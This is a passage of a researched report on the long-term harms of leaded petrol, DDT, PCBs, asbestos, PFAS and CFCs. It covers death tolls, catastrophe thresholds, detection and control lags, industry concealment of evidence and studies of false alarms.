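Studies that follow individuals have mixed results. In *The association between lead exposure and crime*, Talayero, Robbins and colleagues (2023) reviewed 17 papers but could not combine their results, because only two measured lead and crime in the same way. In Cincinnati, people whose mothers had more lead in their blood during pregnancy had more arrests as adults, but average lead levels in early childhood did not clearly predict arrests. A Chicago study found no clear link between childhood lead and arrests. Talayero and colleagues still think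 that early exposure increases the risk of criminal behaviour, given what lead does to the brain. Lead probably increased crime somewhat, but it doesn't explain most of the rise or fall in crime.

### Could it have been a catastrophe?

If leaded petrol had killed 5.5 million people every year for fifty years, which is an overestimate, it would have killed 275 million people, about 3% of the number alive today. That would be one of the worst harms any technology has caused, but it would count as a global catastrophe only if the threshold were 3% or lower. Leaded petrol also lowered the IQ of far more people, though losing a few points rarely ruins a life.

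Leaded petrol could not plausibly have caused human extinction. Its effects are not self-reinforcing, and blood lead falls within months once the source is gone. Within the range researchers have measured, each extra microgram does less damage to IQ than the one before. The deaths were mostly from heart disease and usually came after people had finished having children. The world's population doubled between 1950 and 1987, while the use of leaded petrol was at its height.

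Average scores on American IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, so lead seems to have slowed an improvement rather than caused a decline. A decline in intelligence might have left societies less able to handle other dangers.

A delayed phase-out would have made the damage much worse. The world has nearly four times as many motor vehicles as in 1980, and most of the growth has been in poorer countries. If those vehicles had burned leaded petrol, billions of people could have had as much lead in their blood as American children did in the 1970s. More children would have lost several IQ points and more adults would have died early, but the world's population would still have been growing.

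## What harm did DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS do?

Lead levels in the blood fall within months once exposure stops. DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS last much longer, and their durability was much of the reason people bought them. A wall sprayed with DDT kept killing mosquitoes for half a year, and PCBs could sit in a hot transformer for decades without burning or breaking down. They were just as durable in soil, fat, lungs or blood. Asbestos has the largest known death toll of the four, more than 200,000 people a year. DDT and PCBs did their best-documented damage to wild animals, and nobody has a credible count of the people PFAS have harmed.

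### DDT, malaria and thin eggshells

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects on contact. During the Second World War, armies used it against the lice that spread typhus and the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and after the war farmers sprayed far larger amounts on crops. DDT was cheap and did people little immediate harm. Rain hardly washed it off, because a litre of water dissolves only about 25 micrograms. But DDT dissolves readily in fat, and animals convert it into DDE, a similar compound that they can barely excrete.

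A chemical that animals store in this way becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain. When a predator's intake and losses balance,

concentration in predator / concentration in prey = (F × A) / L,

where F is the weight of food it eats each day as a share of its own weight, A is the share of the chemical it absorbs, and L is the rate at which it loses the chemical per day. With invented figures, suppose a predator eats 2% of its weight a day and absorbs 80% of the chemical. If half of its store takes a year to clear, L is about 0.0019, and the predator ends up with roughly eight times its prey's concentration. Three such steps multiply the concentration about 600 times. If half cleared in a day, the predator would have only about 2% of its prey's concentration, and the chemical would fade out along the chain.

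DDE disrupts the gland that forms eggshells in birds of prey, so the shells are thin and crack under the parent's weight. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared shells collected over many decades and found that peregrine falcons' shells had become nearly a fifth lighter from about 1947, just after DDT came into general use. By the mid-1960s peregrines no longer bred in the eastern United States, and fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles nested in the country outside Alaska. Shooting also contributed to the eagles' decline, and in Britain a more poisonous insecticide, dieldrin, killed many adult falcons. Both species recovered after the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and surveys in 2018 and 2019 put the number of eagle pairs at about 71,000.

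The evidence of harm to people is weaker. In 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic, based on animal and laboratory experiments and limited evidence of three cancers in people. Most studies found no link with breast cancer, but they usually measured DDT in middle-aged women. Barbara Cohn and colleagues (2007) instead used blood that young Californian women had given in the 1960s. Among women who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use in 1945, those with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of breast cancer before age 50. The study included only 129 women with cancer, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

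DDT also saved a great many lives. If it prevented one million malaria deaths a year for a little over two decades, it saved more than 20 million people, far more than anyone has shown it to have killed. The most quoted figure, from a 1970 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, is 500 million malaria deaths prevented over that period. That can't be right, because it would mean more than 20 million a year, when about 50 million people a year died of all causes and malaria killed a few million at most. In Sri Lanka, malaria cases fell from about a million a year to 18 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying, and about 600,000 people caught malaria in 1968 and early 1969.

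Most of the damage DDT did to birds came from spraying fields. Malaria control needs only small amounts on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived pollutants that took effect in 2004 and now has 186 parties, therefore restricted DDT to the control of disease-carrying insects. That exemption still applies in 2026, and a few countries use it. However, many mosquitoes now resist DDT, and bed nets prevent more malaria cases than spraying does. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that malaria programmes had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, about a tenth of them through indoor spraying with DDT and other insecticides.

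### PCBs and killer whales

PCBs are oily compounds that don't conduct electricity, hardly burn and rarely react with anything, so manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with them. They also used PCBs in paint, sealants and carbonless copy paper. Companies made more than a million tonnes between 1930 and 1993, largely for electrical equipment, so electrification is partly responsible for PCBs, as it is for the CFCs in refrigerators.

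IARC has classified PCBs as a cause of cancer in people since 2013, mainly because of evidence on melanoma, a skin cancer. High doses are poisonous. In 1968, rice oil contaminated with PCBs made about 2,000 people ill in Japan, but heating had turned part of the PCBs into more toxic compounds, so the episode is a poor guide to ordinary exposure. There is no reliable estimate of how many people PCBs have killed.

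The damage is clearer in the sea, where PCBs build up as DDE does. Researchers have found elevated levels throughout the food web of Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast of the United States, from plankton to killer whales. *Time Trends of Persistent Organic Pollutants in Benthic and Pelagic Indicator Fishes* reports that two herring stocks there had 3,400 and 4,800 nanograms of PCBs per gram of fat in 2014, above the 2,400 threshold for harm to young salmon. The paper used the salmon threshold because nobody had established one for herring.

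Killer whales are at the top of this food web and live for decades, and mothers pass much of their stored PCBs to their calves in milk. *PCB pollution continues to impact populations of orcas and other dolphins* pools samples from 929 stranded and 152 living whales, dolphins and porpoises in European waters. Killer whales, bottlenose dolphins and striped dolphins had average PCB levels well above every known toxicity threshold for marine mammals. Several small or shrinking populations were also producing few young, an expected effect of PCBs, although this correlation can't exclude other causes. PCB levels fell after the European ban of the mid-1980s but have since levelled off in British porpoises and in striped dolphins in the western Mediterranean.

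Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues (2018) grouped killer whale populations by the PCBs in adult females and modelled how such levels would affect calf survival and immunity over 100 years. More than half of the world's populations appeared to be at risk. Norway's appeared safe because the model used an estimate of 10 micrograms per gram of fat, which would allow the population to double. *Preying on seals pushes killer whales from Norway above pollution effects thresholds* reports direct measurements from two females that eat seals as well as fish. One had 22 micrograms per gram, which implies slow population growth, and the other had 107, which implies a high risk of population collapse. Two animals are too few to represent a population, and Norwegian killer whales still raise calves.

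PCBs are seldom the only threat to a contaminated population. *Evaluating anthropogenic threats to endangered killer whales to inform effective recovery plans* describes a 100-year simulation of the endangered killer whales that feed around Puget Sound, which included PCBs, underwater noise and the supply of Chinook salmon. The salmon supply had the largest effect on the population's growth. PCBs probably make a struggling population worse off, and in the most contaminated places they may be enough to wipe it out.

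Parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to stop using PCB-containing equipment by 2025 and to deal safely with the waste by 2028. Lisa Melymuk and colleagues (2022) judged that at most 30% of countries were on track to meet the 2028 deadline, and that more than 10 million tonnes of PCB-containing material remained, mostly in countries that lack the means to destroy it. The Czech Republic and the Canadian province of Ontario had cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99% in ten years. The United States, which never ratified the treaty, had cut its stock by only about 3% since 2006.

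### Asbestos deaths decades after exposure

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine fibres. WHO's *Elimination of asbestos-related diseases* lists its useful properties as strength, poor heat conduction and resistance to chemical attack. Builders used it in cement sheets, roofing and pipe insulation, and carmakers used it in brakes.

Inhaled asbestos fibres can lodge deep in the lungs. The cells that normally clear dust try to engulf them, but many fibres are too long to engulf and too durable to dissolve. The cells keep releasing inflammatory chemicals, which scar the tissue and damage the DNA of nearby cells. The resulting diseases include lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen), and they usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure.

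WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work, over 70% of all deaths from work-related cancer. *ARD Mortality by Country and Disease*, a table from the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, cites a figure of 222,321 for 2016 from IHME's Global Burden of Disease study. Lung cancer accounted for 181,450 of those deaths, mesothelioma for 27,612, cancers of the larynx and ovary for 9,765 and asbestosis for 3,495.

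Older WHO estimates, of 90,000 to 107,000, were about half as high, and nearly all of the increase since then is in lung cancer. Doctors can attribute most mesotheliomas to asbestos, because little else causes them. Lung cancer has many causes, above all smoking, so researchers estimate the share due to asbestos statistically, partly from how common mesothelioma is in each country. Where doctors seldom diagnose mesothelioma, these estimates are little better than guesses.

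World asbestos consumption peaked at about 4.7 million tonnes a year around 1980. Asbestos diseases take 20 to 50 years to appear, so people who breathed in fibres then would mostly fall ill between 2000 and 2030. This delay explains why bans have so far done little to reduce deaths. Australia banned all asbestos at the end of 2003, yet asbestos still contributes to about 4,000 deaths there each year, according to the Asbestos Safety and Eradication Agency's *Chrysotile Asbestos* (2021). Worldwide, asbestos deaths rose steadily from 1990 to 2023, according to a presentation by the occupational health researcher Jukka Takala, summarised in the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Global Asbestos Mortality* (2025).

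More than 50 of WHO's member states have banned asbestos, but others still mine and use more than a million tonnes a year. A crude calculation, dividing peak consumption by the current death toll, gives roughly one death for every 21 tonnes. At that ratio, a million tonnes a year would eventually cause about 47,000 deaths a year. The true number could be much lower if builders now handle the material more carefully, or if most of it stays locked in cement. The United States banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos its industry still used, only in 2024. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a newsletter essay, describes a more recent proposal that would weaken the methods behind the asbestos rules and other American chemical regulations.

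### PFAS in nearly everyone's blood

PFAS contain chains of carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. The carbon-fluorine bond is among the strongest in organic chemistry, and it lets PFAS withstand heat and repel water and grease. Industry has used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, food packaging, firefighting foam and microchip manufacturing. The European Court of Auditors (2026), in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS*, counts about 10,000 such compounds, of which companies make and use more than 1,400.

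Almost nothing in nature breaks the carbon-fluorine bonds in PFAS, so the chemicals stay in soil and groundwater and reach people mainly through food and water. The best-known ones, PFOA and PFOS, bind to proteins in the blood instead of dissolving in fat as DDT does. The kidneys reabsorb much of what they filter out, and the body takes several years to clear half of the amount it holds. American surveys have found PFAS in the blood of more than 95% of people. As manufacturers phased out PFOS and PFOA, average blood levels in Americans fell between 1999 and 2018, by more than 85% for PFOS and more than 70% for PFOA.

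In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies graded the evidence on PFAS and human health. A grade of "sufficient" means that studies consistently find an association, not that the committee judged PFAS to be the cause.

| Health effect | Evidence of an association |
|---|---|
| Weaker antibody response to vaccines | Sufficient |
| Raised cholesterol | Sufficient |
| Reduced growth before and after birth | Sufficient |
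| Kidney cancer | Sufficient |
| Testicular cancer | Limited |
| Breast cancer | Limited |
| Thyroid disease | Limited |
| Changes in liver enzymes | Limited |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Limited |
| Ulcerative colitis (a bowel disease) | Limited |

Even the "sufficient" effects differ in how worrying they are. Philippe Grandjean and colleagues (2012) followed 587 children in the Faroe Islands and found that those with twice as much PFAS in their blood at age five had about half the antibody levels two years later. It is less clear whether such children catch more infections. The link with low birth weight may be only partly causal, because women whose blood volume and kidney filtration rise less in pregnancy tend to have both smaller babies and more PFAS in their blood. When Kyle Steenland and colleagues (2018) looked only at studies that took blood early in pregnancy, most of the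 association with PFOA disappeared. IARC classified PFOA as carcinogenic in 2023, mostly because of animal experiments and changes seen in the cells of exposed people. It considered the direct evidence on kidney and testicular cancer limited.

No global death toll exists for PFAS. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) puts their health costs in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year, which matches a 2019 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers. This estimate depends on treating associations like those in the table as causes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2024 that its new limits on PFAS in drinking water would prevent about 9,600 deaths over roughly 80 years, or around 120 a year. That figure covers only one country and one source of exposure, but it suggests that PFAS kill far fewer people than asbestos does.

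Those limits are now in dispute. They allow 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each of PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, a compound that industry adopted as a substitute for PFOA (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026). A further rule covers mixtures:

hazard index = PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + GenX/10 + PFBS/2,000,

with each concentration in parts per trillion. The index must not exceed 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 6 of GenX meets both individual limits but has an index of 1.2, so the supplier would have to treat it.

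In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give suppliers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and that it would drop the other limits. According to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal appeals court declined in January 2026 to strike down the other limits without a full hearing. The agency formally proposed both changes in May 2026, and the court heard arguments in September. Neither change was final by 21 November, so the 2024 rule still applied.

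The EPA says it is dropping the limits because the previous administration skipped steps that the law requires, and that new limits on the same compounds could be stricter. Other decisions are harder to explain on procedural grounds. The agency has delayed a rule that requires companies to report their use of PFAS, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In September it withdrew guidance for keeping PFAS out of drinking water, a setback for North Carolina, where about 3.5 million people drink contaminated water (Weston, *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water*, 2026).

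The European Union is moving slowly towards a much broader ban. In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting the manufacture and sale of all non-degradable PFAS, with exceptions for some uses. The consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, according to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026), a presentation by an official at the EU's chemicals agency. The agency's second expert committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027. Limits on PFAS in food packaging took effect in August 2026 (Houba, 2026, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*). But the auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks on the existing PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

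### Did any of them threaten more than separate lives?

DDT, PCBs and PFAS have spread through air, water and food to places where nobody used them. Scientists found DDT in Antarctic penguins in the 1960s. Asbestos reached most countries through trade, but its fibres mainly harm people who work with it or live close to it.

| Substance | Exposure | Change since controls began | Whole populations at risk |
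|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | Worldwide | Birds of prey recovered | Several birds of prey, in some regions |
| PCBs | Worldwide | Levels fell, then stalled in some seas | Some killer whales and dolphins |
| Asbestos | Local, in many countries | Deaths still rising worldwide in 2023 | None |
| PFAS | Worldwide | PFOA and PFOS in blood fell sharply | None known |

Asbestos has killed the most people, but these deaths do not stop the rest of society from functioning. Even if it had killed 222,000 people every year from 1990 to 2023, the total would be about 7.5 million, equal to roughly 0.1% of today's population. That is well below any usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

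DDE and PCBs killed far fewer people than asbestos did, and may not have killed many at all, but they show how a chemical can endanger a whole population. Animals exposed to them raised fewer young, even at doses that left most adults alive and in places far from where people had used DDT or PCBs. A persistent compound with the same effect on human fertility would have been much more dangerous than asbestos. None of the four has an effect close to that at the doses most people receive, but the chemists who developed them had not tested for it.

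In 2013, Linn Persson and colleagues set out three conditions for a chemical to threaten the planet as a whole. It must disrupt a vital process of the Earth system, the disruption must go undiscovered until it is global or bound to become so, and the effect must be hard to reverse. CFCs came closest, though scientists suspected them early enough to prevent a global collapse of the ozone layer. PCBs and PFAS are hard to remove from the environment, but no one has shown that they disrupt such a process. DDT had its worst effects on particular species, and asbestos meets none of the conditions.

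### Have new chemicals passed a planetary boundary?

In 2022 Persson and another group of colleagues made a much stronger claim about chemicals in general. They used the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009 to set safe limits on the changes people make to the Earth. Some of its limits are numbers, such as a 5% loss of ozone from the pre-industrial level and, for climate, 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The framework set no number for chemical pollution, a category that scientists later renamed "novel entities", according to *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, and that includes plastics and other new materials.

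Persson and her colleagues argued that humanity had passed this boundary because companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than anyone could assess or monitor them. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary*", objected that they had not shown where the boundary lay. He thought they had measured society's capacity to screen chemicals rather than a limit of the planet, though he agreed that people had probably crossed the planetary boundary. He compared the state of knowledge to what was known about carbon dioxide in 1956, when the physicist Gilbert Plass estimated that doubling it would warm the Earth by 3.6 °C.

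In 2023 Katherine Richardson and colleagues set the boundary at zero, meaning that no novel entity should be in the environment unless scientists have fully assessed it. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, consider that unworkable, though several of them had worked on the 2022 paper. Societies depend on many of these substances, and a limit of zero doesn't help decide which chemicals to deal with first. It also cannot be compared with the other boundaries, which rest on estimates of risk. A boundary is hard to set because thousands of substances affect many processes in different ways, whereas a single quantity, the thickness of the ozone layer, captures most of the damage from CFCs. Jahnke and colleagues propose measuring production, accumulation in the environment and biological effects separately, but they have not set safe limits for any of the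 three.

Kunnas's objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine most of Persson's evidence. A boundary that nobody can locate should not count against industrial chemistry as a global catastrophe, or even as a near-miss. But the uncertainty does weaken any inference from the lack of known disasters, because testing covers so few of the substances in use. The European Union, which has gone further than most governments, has set limits in food for four of the 1,400 or more PFAS that companies make and use.

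## Were these harms unnoticed, or noticed and ignored?

For five of the seven substances covered so far, somebody with the relevant expertise raised the alarm before the product was in wide use or about a year afterwards. The common claim that slow harms grew unnoticed for decades is largely true of CFCs.

### Seven timelines

The detection lag is the time between wide use of a technology and accepted evidence of its harm, and the control lag is the time between that evidence and effective control. Both depend on judgements about dates, and the years of wide use below are approximate. A warning counts as credible if it came from someone with relevant expertise, even if only colleagues heard it. Evidence counts as accepted once most specialists or an official scientific body endorsed it. Control counts as effective if it was followed by a lasting fall in use or exposure in at least one large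 country. For carbon dioxide and CFCs, which mix through the whole atmosphere, the fall must be worldwide.

| Substance | Wide use | First credible warning | Accepted evidence | First effective control | Detection lag (years) | Control lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1850 | 1965 | 1995 | None yet | 145 | 31 so far |
| CFCs | 1960 | 1974 | 1987 | 1987 | 27 | 0 |
| Leaded petrol | 1940 | 1922 | 1979 | 1975 | 39 | −4 |
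| DDT | 1945 | 1946 | 1969 | 1972 | 24 | 3 |
| PCBs | 1940 | 1937 | 1972 | 1976 | 32 | 4 |
| Asbestos | 1900 | 1898 | 1930 | 1972 | 30 | 42 |
| PFAS (later dates for PFOS only) | 1960 | 1961 | 2002 | 2002 | 42 | 0 |

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the planet, and the British engineer Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that it already had, but both expected the warming to do good. In 1965, scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that it could do harm. In 1995, the IPCC concluded that people were probably changing the climate.

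Two US government biologists, Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, described DDT's effects on fish and wildlife in 1946. In 1969, a federal commission advised ending nearly all American uses of DDT. Cecil Drinker of Harvard reported in 1937 that PCBs and similar compounds damaged the livers of rats, and a US government task force confirmed the wider danger in 1972.

Leaded petrol has a negative control lag because regulators began to control it before the best-known evidence that low doses of lead harm children's learning, which came in 1979 (Mielke 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). They acted partly to protect catalytic converters, which new American cars needed from 1975 and which lead ruins. The EPA also wrote rules on health grounds, because it feared that engineers would invent a converter that tolerated lead. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium,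 companies fought those rules as far as the Supreme Court and lost.

The American phase-out of CFC spray cans in the late 1970s was not an effective control. World production rose again as demand for refrigerators and air conditioners grew, according to the preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001).

The split between detection lag and control lag can be misleading because it depends on which date counts as detection. Doctors accepted by 1930 that asbestos scars the lungs, but only around 1955 that it causes lung cancer. Using 1955 instead of 1930 lengthens the detection lag from 30 years to 55 and shortens the control lag from 42 years to 17, but people breathed the fibres for 72 years either way. Delaying agreement about the evidence makes the control lag look shorter without protecting anybody, so the short control lags in the table are weak evidence that governments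 responded quickly.

The time from first warning to effective control was 13 years for CFCs, 26 for DDT, 39 for PCBs, 41 for PFOS, 53 for leaded petrol and 74 for asbestos. For carbon dioxide it is 61 years so far.

### What hid the damage

Early warnings were hard to test because the amounts of pollutant were too small to measure. Mielke writes that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead at the low levels that mattered. Laboratories in general could do so only from the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. CFC-11 was even scarcer in the air, at about 70 molecules per trillion molecules of air in the northern hemisphere in 1971.

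Long latency hid the asbestos deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that use of a material doubles every ten years and that its victims fall ill 30 years after exposure. By the time doctors can count the illnesses caused by a given year's use, yearly use has grown eightfold, and only an eighth of all the material ever used was used long enough ago to have made anybody ill. The other seven-eighths will cause illnesses that are not yet in the statistics.

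Researchers also lacked an unexposed population for comparison. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist paid by the lead industry, found lead in workers who did not handle the fuel additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. But these workers were in the same factory as those who did handle it. When critics objected, he tested villagers near Mexico City and found lead in them too. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes.

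The manufacturer 3M had the same problem with PFOS. In the late 1990s its chemists found the compound in blood from donors across the United States. To find American blood without it, they had to use samples from military recruits stored since around the Korean War.

Many of the injuries were also too slight for a doctor to diagnose. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, testified in 1925 that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. A child who loses three IQ points has no symptom to report, and nobody can identify which elderly people died early because of lead. Kehoe treated lead poisoning as something a person either had or did not have, so his method missed the millions of people with smaller injuries.

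### What new instruments revealed

In 1957 James Lovelock invented the electron capture detector. A weak radioactive source fills a small chamber with free electrons, which carry a steady current. Molecules that contain chlorine capture electrons easily, so the current drops when they pass through. Lovelock attached the detector to a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture of gases into its components. According to Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland and then in every sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica.

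Lovelock's detector showed that the chlorofluorocarbon CFC-11 was in the air, but not whether it did harm. He wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland proposed to study what would eventually happen to the gas in the atmosphere. He included the idea in his yearly funding proposal to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had supported his work on radioactivity since 1956. The commission agreed, provided he took the money from his existing projects.

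Rowland and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, had almost no experience of atmospheric chemistry. They worked out that CFCs would break down only in the stratosphere, and calculated that a molecule of CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years on average. Measurements two decades later put the figure at 50 years. In 1975, balloon samples confirmed that the gas thinned out with height as they had predicted.

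Lovelock's detector helped expose other chemicals. While testing wildlife for DDT, the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen kept finding unfamiliar compounds. In 1966 he identified them as PCBs, which companies had been selling for more than 35 years.

The geochemist Clair Patterson came across the lead problem while measuring the age of the Earth. His chemicals and the soil and ice he tested contained far more lead than theory predicted. Patterson suspected that people had contaminated the whole planet, though most chemists would have treated the extra lead as a nuisance. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where everyone wore gowns and masks, so that he could measure the lead in a sample without contaminating it.

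Patterson then measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific and dated layers of Greenland ice, which gave him the comparison that Kehoe lacked. Needleman reports that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancestors, and more recent estimates are higher. Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused "typical" levels, which could still be harmful, with "natural" ones.

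Detecting some harms took patience more than new equipment. The long Antarctic record that revealed the ozone hole came from a type of spectrometer designed in the 1920s, which compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide, which began in 1958, used a precise new gas analyser to sample clean air at remote sites. Within a few years they showed that carbon dioxide was building up.

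### The warnings about leaded petrol

The harm from leaded petrol did not surprise experts on lead. William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would linger at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered public health. Thomas Midgley replied that it had, although "no actual experimental data has been taken", and predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Needleman and Gee cite this exchange in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* as an early example of a company asserting safety without evidence.

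General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the fuel on animals. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and the contract let the company approve drafts before publication. The bureau replaced the word "lead" with "ethyl" in its internal letters. Henderson, who had already refused to do such research for General Motors, also refused to join the bureau's study. He wanted absolute proof of safety before anyone sold the fuel. Soon afterwards he lost his long-standing contracts with the bureau and with Standard Oil.

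In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of poisoning from tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded fuel. Workers at other plants had already died. The day after the fifth death, the U.S. Bureau of Mines reported that animals exposed to exhaust from leaded fuel had come to no harm. Scientists including the dean of Harvard Medical School said the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

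The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Henderson had warned the month before that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Kehoe, speaking for the industry, said that the companies would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but that they should not give up such a useful product on the basis of opinions. Historians call the principle that sales may continue until critics prove harm the Kehoe rule. Henderson wanted the makers to prove safety before selling.

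A committee of seven scientists then examined drivers and garage workers in Ohio. It found no poisoning from the fuel and no good reason for a ban, but it noticed that lead dust collected wherever many cars were kept together, and it recommended further publicly funded research. These remarks are preserved with the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). The finding was reasonable for the methods of the time, but it was weak evidence about a poison that accumulates over decades. The government did not keep up the research, and for the next 50 years industry paid for nearly all the work on lead, most of it by Kehoe.

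The Kehoe rule was less fair than it sounds. A ban should rest on more than a hunch, but in 1925 no laboratory could have detected the harm Henderson described, and the only people with money to look for it sold the product. Needleman and Gee also say that alcohol would have stopped engine knock just as well and more cleanly, though less profitably. If so, waiting for proof of safety would have cost motorists little.

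Patterson's evidence also met resistance. When a medical journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he recommended publishing it so that readers could see Patterson's faults. Patterson told Needleman that representatives of Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results. He refused, and afterwards lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The National Academy of Sciences left him off its 1970 committee on lead in the air.

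In 1972, when the EPA first proposed limits on lead in gasoline, it argued that the law didn't require irrefutable evidence of harm. It had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

### What companies knew about asbestos, carbon dioxide and PFAS

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1930 government doctors found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 British asbestos workers. Britain required dust control the following year, but only in factories, which left out the builders and insulation workers who handled the finished products.

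From 1936, American asbestos companies paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for research, on condition that they controlled publication. By 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, had found tumours in most of a small group of mice that breathed asbestos dust. The companies had the references to cancer removed before the results appeared in 1951. Needleman and Gee describe a milder version of this practice, in which manufacturers asked researchers to write "tumour" or "malignancy" instead of "cancer".

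Exxon's scientists understood climate change well. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected the global temperature projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, and on average they predicted 0.20 °C of warming per decade. Supran and his colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than predicting no change. Exxon's averaged 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

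University and government scientists knew about as much as Exxon did. Many of Exxon's projections came from published models, and its scientists published some of their own work in journals. The evidence against the company is that it kept telling the public, through its executives and advertisements, that the science was too uncertain to act on, long after its own researchers had projected the warming. Better public knowledge alone would probably not have produced effective controls, because emissions have kept rising since 1995.

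PFAS companies, by contrast, knew things that outsiders didn't. In 2023 Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff analysed 39 industry documents. The documents show that in 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that the company's Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised extreme care in handling them. By 1980 DuPont and 3M knew that two of eight women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant had given birth to children with defects. Eight births are too few to show that PFOA was the cause, but the companies neither published the finding nor told regulators. In 2005 DuPont, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA claims that it had withheld information. The documents came mostly from lawsuits, so they are probably more damaging than the companies' records as a whole. But this selection doesn't explain why regulators learned only in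 the late 1990s that PFOS was in the blood of the general public.

### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

Looking back only at real harms makes ignoring any warning seem foolish. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has this weakness. Its case studies trace how people responded to the first warnings about hazards such as asbestos and CFCs, and the hazard was real in every case. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

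Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter in the second volume. They searched for cases that critics had called overregulation and found 88. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the suspected risk did not exist.

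| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Still undecided | 32 |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Control would have created another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long refusal to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only saccharin and irradiation involved a technology that regulators thought dangerous. The swine flu campaign did the most harm. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign because of a link to a rare nerve disease.

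Critics had listed global warming, ozone depletion, DDT, PCBs and asbestos in schools as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classified all five as real risks, and Teflon's health effects as undecided. They suggest that companies deliberately spread claims of overregulation, which would explain why so many of the listings were wrong.

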